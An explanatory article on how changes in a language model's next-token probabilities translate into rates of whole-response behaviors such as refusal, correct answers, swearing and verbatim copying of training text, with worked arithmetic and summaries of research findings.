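# From next-token effects to behavior rates in language model outputs

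## What are a next-token effect and a behavior rate?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling program picks one, until the response ends. Researchers who want to understand or control a model often change something inside it or in its prompt and look at the next-token effect, which is the resulting change in the probabilities for one next token. People who deploy a model usually care about its behavior rates, which are how often its finished responses do things like refuse a request or flatter the user.

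The two quantities must be related, since a model builds every response by choosing one token after another, but the relation is loose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, that most current methods for tracing a model's internal computation explain why it produced one specific token. Behaviors that unfold over many tokens remain hard to explain.

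### From logits to a response

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Only differences between logits matter: adding 1 to all three would change nothing. The tokens also compete. Raise the logit of "The" from 0 to 2 and its probability climbs to 42.2%, while "I" drops to 42.2% and "Sure" to 15.5%, although their own logits have not moved.

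The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. It is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above. A token's log-odds equals its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits, so adding 2 to its logit and leaving the others unchanged adds exactly 2 to its log-odds. In the example, this moves "The" from −2.31 to −0.31.

To write a response, the program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive sampling. (The arithmetic in this section assumes a temperature of 1, which means sampling from the softmax probabilities as they stand.) The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is then a product of conditional probabilities, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set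 out:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Any particular long response is very improbable. If each of 100 tokens had a 90% chance, the exact string would turn up only about once in 38,000 tries. A behavior such as refusing covers an enormous number of strings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's input or internal computation, which the researcher compares with a run without the change. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a vector of numbers, the activation, at every token position and adds its own output to it. Steering, a common intervention, adds another vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026) compute v by averaging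 the activations over texts that express a concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not.

Activation patching copies an activation from another run instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the second but replaces one component's activation with the saved value. If "Paris" is more probable in the third run than in the second, the component probably helps carry information about the landmark.

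The third example, adding in-context examples, lengthens the prompt without altering the model itself. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) placed up to 128 question-and-answer pairs before a final question, with every answer consistent with a given persona. They then measured the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as its next token. They also steered the model on the same questions, so they could compare the two interventions on one scale.

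### A behavior is a verdict on a finished response

Refusing and flattering are properties of whole responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write a behavior as an indicator B, which equals 1 if an output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. For a single prompt x, the chance that a sampled response shows it is

P(B = 1 | x) = Σ p(y | x) · B(y)

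summed over all possible responses y. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability of the prompt. A behavior rate averages it over a set of prompts, and the average can hide a good deal: a rate of 10% may mean that every prompt draws the behavior one time in ten, or that one prompt in ten draws it every time.

A behavior rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, the decoding setting and the judge. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had chat models write up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Each prompt then has one fixed response, and the refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and had another language model judge whether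 each response showed the concept.

The judges also differ. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". That rule counts a response that apologizes and then does the task as a refusal, but a judge based on content probably would not. They acknowledged the limits of phrase matching and used a separate classifier to check whether the content was harmful.

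Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a contract. One response begins "I cannot help with legal documents." Another begins "I can do that" and summarizes the contract. Any sensible judge would classify these responses differently, but both begin with "I". Suppose the model begins with "I" 80% of the time, follows "I" with "cannot" 90% of the time, and refuses exactly when a response begins "I cannot". Its refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. An intervention then cuts the chance of "cannot" after "I" to 25% without changing the probabilities for the first token. The refusal rate falls to 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, even though the next-token effect at the first position is zero.

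These numbers are invented, but the overlap is a practical worry because "I" is the usual first token of a refusal in several of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. The first-token measurement lacks the continuation value, which is the probability that a response will show the behavior given the tokens produced so far.

There is no gap between next-token effects and behavior rates when the output is one token long. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines a behavior in the same yes/no way and studies models that output only their single most probable next token. The judge evaluates only that token, so the logits at one position determine the verdict for each prompt.

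### Why researchers measure one position anyway

The obvious reason to measure a next-token effect instead of a behavior rate is that it takes less computation. One forward pass, a single run of the network over the text, gives the entire next-token distribution. Generating a 512-token response takes 512 steps in sequence, and estimating a rate takes many responses. Jones and colleagues faced this choice when they measured elicitation probabilities. Computing the probability of one specific output took a single forward pass, but that probability might not reflect how likely the model was to produce anything useful to a misuser. Repeated sampling came closer to what they wanted to know but took much more computation.

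Sampling is also noisy. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n independent samples is √(p(1−p)/n), so 32 samples on a prompt with a true rate of 50% give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a 5-point shift from an intervention. Computed probabilities have no sampling noise. For tests in which the model answers with its first token, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends scoring each question by the probability of the correct token. If the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller limits this advice to tests without written reasoning before the answer, which excludes many current uses of these models.

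Logits change smoothly as activations change, so a backward pass, which computes gradients, can estimate the effect of every internal component at once. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections between components in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on the order of 10,000. The basic gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. There is no comparable shortcut for a sampled response, because each draw jumps from one token to another and the finished response is scored 0 or 1.

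*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that gradient estimates, even of next-token effects, can be far from the effects measured by exact patching. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Measuring a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the remaining ones lowered the error on single prompts by up to 26% with the same amount of compute. The corrected estimates still concern a score at one position, so the effect on whole responses is a further question.

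### The usual measures, and what +2 is worth

The logit difference is the logit of one token minus the logit of another, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 on a task where the model must pick the right name, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference doesn't determine the combined probability of the two tokens. It is about 3.5 whether their probabilities are 97% and 3% or 0.97% and 0.03%.

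Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most because of how transformers work. Each component adds its output to a running sum, and the logits are nearly a linear function of that sum. A component can therefore easily add 1 to a logit difference from any starting point, but it cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability. They also warn that the logit difference can rise only because the wrong answer has become less likely, which may happen when an intervention damages the model generally.

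Other researchers report the probability of a target token, which is easier to read and takes the whole vocabulary into account. Zhang and Nanda found that this measure can miss components that work against the correct answer. This is plausible because a probability already near zero can't fall much further.

When a behavior has several typical openings, researchers can track a set of opening tokens and sum their probabilities. Arditi and colleagues did this with the tokens that most often begin a refusal, then took the log-odds of the sum. If an intervention adds the same amount to the logit of every token in the set and leaves all other logits unchanged, the log-odds of the set shifts by exactly that amount. If it adds that amount to only some of the tokens in the set, the shift is smaller.

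Converting a log-odds shift into a probability requires the starting point. The table applies the same shift of +2 to five baselines.

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | −4 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 11.9% | −2 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 50.0% | 0 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 88.1% | 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 98.2% | 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 |

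So even for a single token, the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. A log-odds increase of 2 raises the probability most, by about 46 points, when it takes a token from 26.9% to 73.1%. Near 0% or 100%, even large shifts barely change the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token going from 99% to 99.9999%, which requires its logit to rise by 9.22 but adds less than one point to its probability.

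When a token's probability is very low, a real effect on it can be invisible in sampled text. A shift of +2 raises a token's probability sevenfold, from 0.01% to about 0.07%, but the token would very likely not appear at that position in a batch of 32 responses, either before or after the shift. Taimeskhanov and colleagues make the same point about steering, which can change the probabilities of tokens related to a concept while the tokens stay too rare to be sampled. The rate at which the concept appears in responses then looks almost flat.

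## What mathematically links a next-token change to a change in behavior rate?

The link is the continuation value V(y₁ … yₜ), the probability that the judge finds the behavior in a response that begins with the tokens y₁ … yₜ and that the model finishes under the stated decoding settings. Before the first token, V is the behavior rate for the prompt. After the last token, the response is complete, so V equals the judge's verdict, 0 or 1.

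Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a survey of methods that spend extra computation while a model answers, picture generation as a walk through a tree. Each prefix, meaning the beginning of a possible response, is a branching point, and each finished response is a leaf. Some of the methods they cover score unfinished prefixes to decide where to spend more computation. The continuation value at a branching point is the average of the values one token further on, weighted by the next-token probabilities. If h is a prefix and (h, a) is the same prefix with token a added, then

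V(h) = Σₐ p(a | h) · V(h, a)

A forward pass gives p(a | h) but not V(h, a), which researchers usually estimate by sampling many continuations of the prefix. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), which follows how a model's likely final answer shifts as it reasons, uses 16 continuations per prefix and keeps the decoding settings fixed. Sixteen is a small sample, so the standard error is 12.5 percentage points if the true value is 0.5.

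### A change at the first token only

Suppose an intervention changes the distribution over the first token from p to p′ and leaves the model exactly as it was from the second token on. The continuation value V(a) of each first token a is then the same with and without the intervention. The old behavior rate is R = Σₐ p(a) · V(a) and the new one is R′ = Σₐ p′(a) · V(a). Subtracting gives

R′ − R = Σₐ [p′(a) − p(a)] · V(a)

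The bracketed term is the next-token effect, the gain or loss in each token's probability. Multiplying it by that token's continuation value and summing over tokens gives the change in behavior rate.

Take a prompt to which a model responds with one of three openers. The behavior is refusal.

| Opener | Probability before | Refusal value V | Probability after lowering the logit of "I" by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
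| "I" | 60% | 0.9 | 35.6% |
| "Sure" | 30% | 0.05 | 48.3% |
| "Here" | 10% | 0.1 | 16.1% |

The edit lowers the refusal rate from 56.5% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1) to 36.0%. Now suppose the model refuses only half the time after "I", so that V("I") is 0.5, and everything else stays the same. The same edit then lowers the refusal rate from 32.5% to 21.8%. That is a fall of 10.7 points instead of 20.5, even though the first-token distributions are the same in both cases.

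The difference remains in log-odds. The edit shifts the log-odds of the opener "I" by exactly −1 in both cases, but it shifts the log-odds of refusal by −0.84 in the first case and −0.55 in the second.

Only the differences between continuation values matter, because the gains and losses in probability add up to zero. Adding 0.1 to every value would leave the change in rate the same, and if all openers had the same value, no change to the first-token distribution could alter the rate. In the example, "Sure" gains three-quarters of the probability that "I" loses and "Here" gains the rest, so their average value, weighted by those shares, is 0.0625. The fall in refusals is the 24.4 points that "I" loses, multiplied by the difference between its value of 0.9 and that average.

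The change in refusals therefore depends on where the probability goes. If a different edit took the same 24.4 points from "I" and gave them all to "Unfortunately", an opener with a refusal value of 0.95, refusals would rise by 1.2 points. A researcher who tracked only the probability of "I" would have expected a large fall in refusals.

The link is simpler when the behavior is giving one exact answer, because every response that counts must begin with that answer's first token. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that the first token's probability is then an upper bound on the answer's probability, since the model may start correctly and continue with something else. Several answers may also share a first token. The paper's method, which compares a model's answers with human ones, keeps the first-token probability as its estimate only if a check on the rest of the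 answer succeeds. This in effect treats the continuation value as 1 whenever the check succeeds. The method needs one forward pass plus at most one check per answer, and each check scores a fixed text without generating any.

The upper bound doesn't apply to behaviors with many possible openings. If "Sure" and "Here" in the example led to refusals 80% of the time, the refusal rate would be 86%, above the 60% probability of "I".

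The assumption that nothing changes after the first token is strict. Adding a constant to a logit at the first position satisfies it, but steering at every position violates it. So does adding in-context examples, because the model attends to them at every later token. Even an activation edit at only the last token of the prompt can violate it, because attention lets later positions use intermediate results affected by the edit, even after the first token is fixed. Lowering the temperature also changes the distribution at every position, and this generally differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Most interventions of practical interest need a formula that covers all positions.

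### Changes at many positions

Let p now stand for the original model and p′ for the changed one, at every position. Take a response y that the changed model has generated and look up the original model's continuation value after each of its tokens. The values start at R, the original rate, and end at the verdict B(y). The total movement is the sum of the steps:

B(y) − R = Σₜ [V(y₁ … yₜ) − V(y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

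The middle values each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum.

Now average both sides over the responses that the changed model generates. The left side becomes R′ − R. On the right, consider the step that follows a prefix h. The changed model chooses token a with probability p′(a | h), so the average value after the step is Σₐ p′(a | h) · V(h, a). The value before the step is V(h), which equals Σₐ p(a | h) · V(h, a). The difference between them has the same form as before, and

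R′ − R = Σₜ E [ Σₐ (p′(a | h) − p(a | h)) · V(h, a) ]

where E is the average over the prefixes h that the changed model produces just before position t. The prefixes come from the changed model and the continuation values from the original one. The formula is exact, however large the change.

This is a version of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The lemma compares any two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It uses the advantage of an action, which here is V(h, a) − V(h), the amount by which a token raises or lowers the value. Their proof also telescopes, by adding and subtracting the old policy's value at every step. Their setting has rewards along the way and discounts later ones. A lecture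 note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the lemma to language models that receive one reward between 0 and 1 for a finished response. If the reward is the judge's verdict, the expected reward is the behavior rate.

Extending the three-opener example by one token shows how the formula works. Suppose that "I" is followed by "cannot" 90% of the time, which always leads to a refusal, and otherwise by "can", which never does. An intervention lowers the logit of "I" by 1 at the first position and the logit of "cannot" by 1 at the second. The first change lowers the refusal rate by 20.5 points, as before. The second lowers the chance of "cannot" after "I" from 90% to 76.8%, a drop of 13.2 points. It affects only the 35.6% of responses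 that still begin with "I", so it lowers the refusal rate by a further 13.2 × 0.356, or 4.7 points. Together, the two changes lower the refusal rate from 56.5% to 31.3%.

A researcher who measured the second effect on responses from the original model would have weighted it by 60%, the share of those responses that began with "I". They would have calculated a contribution of 7.9 points and predicted a refusal rate of 28.1%, which is 3.2 points too low because the first edit had already removed many of the responses that the second could affect.

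Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. They show that for a small change of policy, averaging over the situations the old policy reaches gives nearly the right answer, with an error that grows with the square of the size of the change. In the example, the error of the prediction from the old prefixes likewise shrinks to about 0.02 points if both logits fall by 0.1 instead of 1.

Another exact formula uses the original model's prefixes with the changed model's continuation values. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives it for training on responses generated by an older copy of the model. The formula weights each response by how much more or less probable its later tokens have become under the new model. Common training objectives omit this weight, so they combine old prefixes with old values, as in the calculation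 that gave 28.1% above.

Measuring the first position of a response gives p′ − p only for the empty prefix. This measurement doesn't include continuation values, so it can't show whether an opener settles the outcome or hardly affects it. It also omits the intervention's direct effects at later positions, which may reinforce or cancel the first effect. Measuring the later positions on a fixed set of old responses would still leave out the change in which prefixes the model reaches.

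Filling in all the missing terms would take a lot of computation. With 16 continuations for each of five candidate tokens at 500 positions, a single response would require 40,000 continuations. Researchers save computation by estimating values at only a few points. *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, does this at fixed fractions of a response's length. Because the steps telescope, the difference between two neighboring points is the sum of the token-level changes between them, but it doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered the value. Anyone who only wants the new behavior rate would do better to sample responses from the changed model and count how many show the behavior. The formula is more useful for working out why an intervention with a large next-token effect barely changed a rate, or why one with a small effect changed it a lot.

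### An upper limit from total variation

Without any continuation values, the next-token effects can still limit how far a rate can move. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, p′) = ½ Σₐ |p′(a) − p(a)|

It equals the total probability that moves from some tokens to others. In the three-opener example it is 0.244, because "I" loses 24.4 points and the other two gain them. Continuation values lie between 0 and 1. The most that a change at one position can do to the rate is therefore to take all that probability from tokens with value 0 and give it to tokens with value 1, or the other way round. Applying this at every position gives

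|R′ − R| ≤ Σₜ E [ TV(p(· | h), p′(· | h)) ]

with the average again over the changed model's prefixes.

If the total is tiny, the bound guarantees that no behavior has changed much. Otherwise it is usually far too loose to predict anything. It assumes the most extreme continuation values at every position, but in practice much of the probability moves between tokens with nearly the same value, such as two synonyms. Multiplying the distance at each prefix by the gap between the highest and lowest values there gives a tighter limit, but requires knowing the values. In the version of the example with V("I") = 0.5, the limit falls from 24.4 to 11.0 points, close to the true 10.7. The bound also ignores the signs of the changes, so it doesn't account for a push toward refusal at one position offsetting a push away from it at another.

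The total also grows with length. An average distance of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, but a rate cannot change by more than 1. Li and colleagues found the same problem with a related quantity, the error from using old prefixes with old values. They considered a response of 4,096 tokens and assumed that the two models differed by at most 0.0001 at each token in Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. The classical bound on the error was 1,677, for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their own bounds reduced this to 8.2, or 4.1 with some further assumptions about total variation, but both are still too high to rule anything out in that example.

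Mao and colleagues bound the same error by weighting a change at position t of a T-token response in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. They conclude that training should restrict changes to early tokens more tightly than changes to late ones, which is sensible protection against the worst case. In the exact formula, though, early positions have no extra weight. An early token matters more only if the values of its alternatives differ more, and forking tokens, where these values differ sharply, can also come late.

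### Forced first tokens on mathematics problems

Kim and No measured continuation values for the first token directly in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026). The behavior was reaching the correct answer to a mathematics problem. For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, skipping blank space and formatting markers. They then forced the response to begin with the token at a given rank and let the model write the rest as usual. These first tokens were mostly words such as "First", "Let" and "To".

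They tested nine pairs of a model and a problem set, six of which are in the table. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and BigMath-Easy consists of the easier levels of a larger collection.

| Model | Problems | Mean probability of top opener | Mean probability of 20th opener | Correct with top opener | Correct with 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 73.9% | 1 in 8,100 | 70.83% | 67.95% |
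| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | BigMath-Easy | 71.1% | 1 in 1,600 | 43.11% | 36.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 65.3% | 1 in 78,000 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GSM8K | 77.3% | 1 in 18 million | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GSM8K | 97.4% | 1 in 265,000 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 99.5% | 1 in 3.1 million | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Across all nine pairs, the top opener was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the 20th, but the share of correct answers differed by at most 6.3 percentage points.

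Consider what this implies for an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Suppose it moved the whole 65.3% from the top opener to the 20th and changed nothing else. The next-token effect would be enormous, and the total variation bound would allow accuracy to move by 65 points. Multiplying 65.3% by the 2.3-point gap in correctness gives an expected loss of only about 1.5 points. (This is approximate, because it multiplies two averages over problems.)

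"Nearly flat" can mislead. Qwen3.6-27B's drop in accuracy from 96.39% to 90.13% looks modest, but its error rate rises from 3.6% to 9.9%, almost three times as high, which someone studying errors would call a large effect. The figures are also averages over problems, so an opener could help on some problems and hurt on others without the average showing it. They cover only the model's 20 most probable openers, so they don't measure the effect of less plausible ones.

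The pattern was weaker in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Kim and No compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B on GSM8K. In the base model, the probabilities were spread more evenly across openers, and correctness fell from 70.01% with the top opener to 55.30% with the 20th, a gap of 14.7 points. In the instruction-tuned version, the gap was 0.03 points. So the choice of opener affected correctness less in the model with the stronger preference among openers. The comparison doesn't identify which stage of training made the difference, but Kim and No point to reinforcement learning as a likely contributor. A common form of it gives every token in a successful response the same credit, including the opener, and in their training runs the top opener's probability rose steadily.

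Two openers can have nearly equal continuation values for one behavior and very different values for another. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models, which write out long working before answering. The researchers took working that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that first token with "To", kept the next 49 tokens and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the smallest model then wrote an average of 275 further tokens instead of 1,609, while its accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 86.3%. The first token has a small effect on the continuation value for "answers correctly", but probably a large one for "writes more than a thousand tokens of working".

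The result was different on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Liu and colleagues replaced "To" or "First" with "Okay" in the working of an 8-billion-parameter model and again kept the next 49 tokens. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 78.1%, and the remaining working grew from 337 tokens to 2,272. This may be because brief working is enough for grade-school problems but not for these. The reverse swap, from "Okay" or "Alright" to "To", lowered the same model's accuracy by only 2.4 points. The effect of an opener depended on the text that followed it as well as on the task.

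In factual questions, the first token of the answer often carries part of the answer, and there the values differ much more. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the correct answer. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on which of 16 models they tested. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. Supplying the correct first token fixed about two thirds of the errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but fewer than a third when the model had ranked it below the top thousand.

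## How do small per-token changes multiply over a long response?

Many interventions, such as steering, act at every token. They may shift each next-token distribution only slightly, but they do so several hundred times in one response. Calculating the combined effect exactly requires continuation values at every position, which take a lot of computation to estimate. Simple arithmetic is enough, though, for two kinds of behavior: those that require every token to be right, such as reciting a poem word for word, and those that require only one occurrence anywhere in the response, such as a single swear word.

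### Every token or any token

If the behavior is producing one exact string, its rate is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, each computed given the correct tokens before it. Suppose a string has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. The model then produces the whole string with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. An intervention that raises every token's probability to 0.99 increases the rate to 61%, although the gain at each position is only one percentage point, or 0.7 in log-odds.

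The table applies the same shift to 50-token strings with different starting points.

| Each token before | Each token after | Whole string before | Whole string after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.9% | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 1 in 540 million |
| 90% | 94.8% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| 98% | 99% | 36.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

In the first row, the string becomes about two million times as probable, but it would still almost never appear. A small increase δ in a token's logit raises the log of its probability p by about δ(1 − p). Raising every token's logit by δ therefore raises the string's log probability by about δ times the sum of (1 − p) over its tokens. Nearly certain tokens add almost nothing to this sum, so most of the gain comes from the uncertain ones.

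Some behaviors, such as swearing, count if they occur even once in a response. The rate of such a behavior is one minus the probability that it never occurs. If the chance of the behavior at each token (the hazard) is 0.001, the probability that it never occurs in a 500-token response is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so the behavior rate is 39%. Halving the hazard lowers the rate to 22%. If the hazard is 0.01, the rate is 99.3%, and halving the hazard lowers it only to 91.8%. An intervention can therefore remove half of all swear words and leave nearly as many responses with at least one.

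This calculation assumes that every response has the same hazard. If half the responses instead have a hazard of 0.002 and the other half have a hazard of zero, the average is still 0.001, but the rate falls from 39% to 32% because the occurrences are concentrated in fewer responses.

If swear words average 0.001 per token, anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of 500-token responses could contain at least one. That average works out to half a swear word per response. The rate is 50% if no response contains more than one. It falls to 0.1% if one response in a thousand consists entirely of swear words and the rest have none.

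Variation has the opposite effect when every token must be right. If half the prompts give each token a probability of 1 and the other half give 0.96, the average is 0.98, as before. The model now produces the 50-token string 56% of the time instead of 36%, mostly on the prompts with probability 1.

### Verbatim copying of training text

Copying a passage from the training data requires every token to match, and researchers can compute the rate of this behavior exactly. The usual test is to split a passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, give the model the prefix, and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the suffix. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with p_z, the probability that one sampled continuation of passage z's prefix matches its suffix token for token.

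One forward pass with teacher forcing is enough to compute p_z, without generating any text. The model takes the true passage as input and gives the probability of each suffix token given the true text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives p_z. Conditioning on the true text is valid because a response that matches the suffix must have matched it at every earlier token. The product covers only one wording, so behaviors with many wordings need other estimators.

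Hayes and colleagues then asked how many attempts it takes to obtain the passage. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce the suffix at least once with probability p or more. This is at-least-once arithmetic again, with attempts in place of tokens:

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

In one of their examples, greedy decoding from Pythia 12B, an openly available model with 12 billion parameters, missed a 50-token suffix because of one token. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were each the model's most probable next token, but the 37th was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the text diverged from there. Given the correct 37th token, the remaining 13 were again the model's top choices. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the full suffix 16.2% of the time. By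 the formula, four attempts give a better than even chance of obtaining it, and 14 give at least a 90% chance.

The greedy result depends only on which token ranks first at position 37. If the top two tokens were nearly tied, a tiny change in one logit could move the greedy result from 0% to 100% while barely changing the sampled rate.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling from a smaller Pythia model. They generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the chance of seeing the passage at least once matched the formula.

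Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved a 100-token window through each book about 10 characters at a time and computed p_z for the second half of each window, the suffix. They counted a suffix as extractable if p_z was at least 0.1%, which requires an average token probability of at least 87.1%. (Averages here are geometric means, so the product would be the same if every token had the average probability.) The table shows how much of two novels lies in suffixes that meet each of three higher thresholds.

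| Model | Book | p_z ≥ 1% (average token ≥ 91.2%) | p_z ≥ 10% (≥ 95.5%) | p_z ≥ 50% (≥ 98.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

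Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little of most books, as with *Sandman Slim*. It had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contains both novels, even though it had memorized a few books almost completely.

The researchers also tested novels published after the Llama models' training data ended. In one novel, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. That corresponds to an average probability of about 50% per token, which is still good prediction. Nearly doubling that average, to 98.6%, would make the model generate the suffix about half the time.

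A longer prompt can produce a large change of this kind. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B at the 0.1% threshold with 50 tokens of preceding text, compared with nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

### Do errors compound exponentially?

The product rule is also the basis of a well-known argument that language models must fail on long outputs. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the response outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. In a later version of the slides, LeCun (2025) noted that the formula assumes independent errors and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct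 answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from them. The first two are easy to relax. Let eₜ be the chance that token t takes the response outside the set of correct answers, given that no earlier token has done so. The probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of the (1 − eₜ) terms, whether or not errors are independent. When each eₜ is small, this product is close to exp(−Σeₜ), so the probability of a correct answer depends on how fast Σeₜ grows with length.

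Whether a response can recover from an error depends on what the judge accepts. Any wrong token is final if the task requires an exact string. But if the judge reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a response can contain a mistake, correct it and still pass. Miranda suggests modeling this as a process with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a response goes off track with probability 1% at each token and returns with probability 5%. After a few hundred tokens, it has an 83% chance of being on track, which no longer falls with length. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ, which assumes no recovery, would give 0.7% at 500 tokens. Miranda proposes comparing the two models on real success rates but reports no results.

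Cooper and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B regenerate the whole Harry Potter novel from its opening words. They used beam search, a deterministic method that extends several probable continuations in parallel, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph but recovered and continued with the right text. Recovery is unusually easy with a memorized book because the correct continuation is so probable at every point.

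Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that errors concentrate at a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They propose two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate of all the others, approaches zero as context accumulates. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

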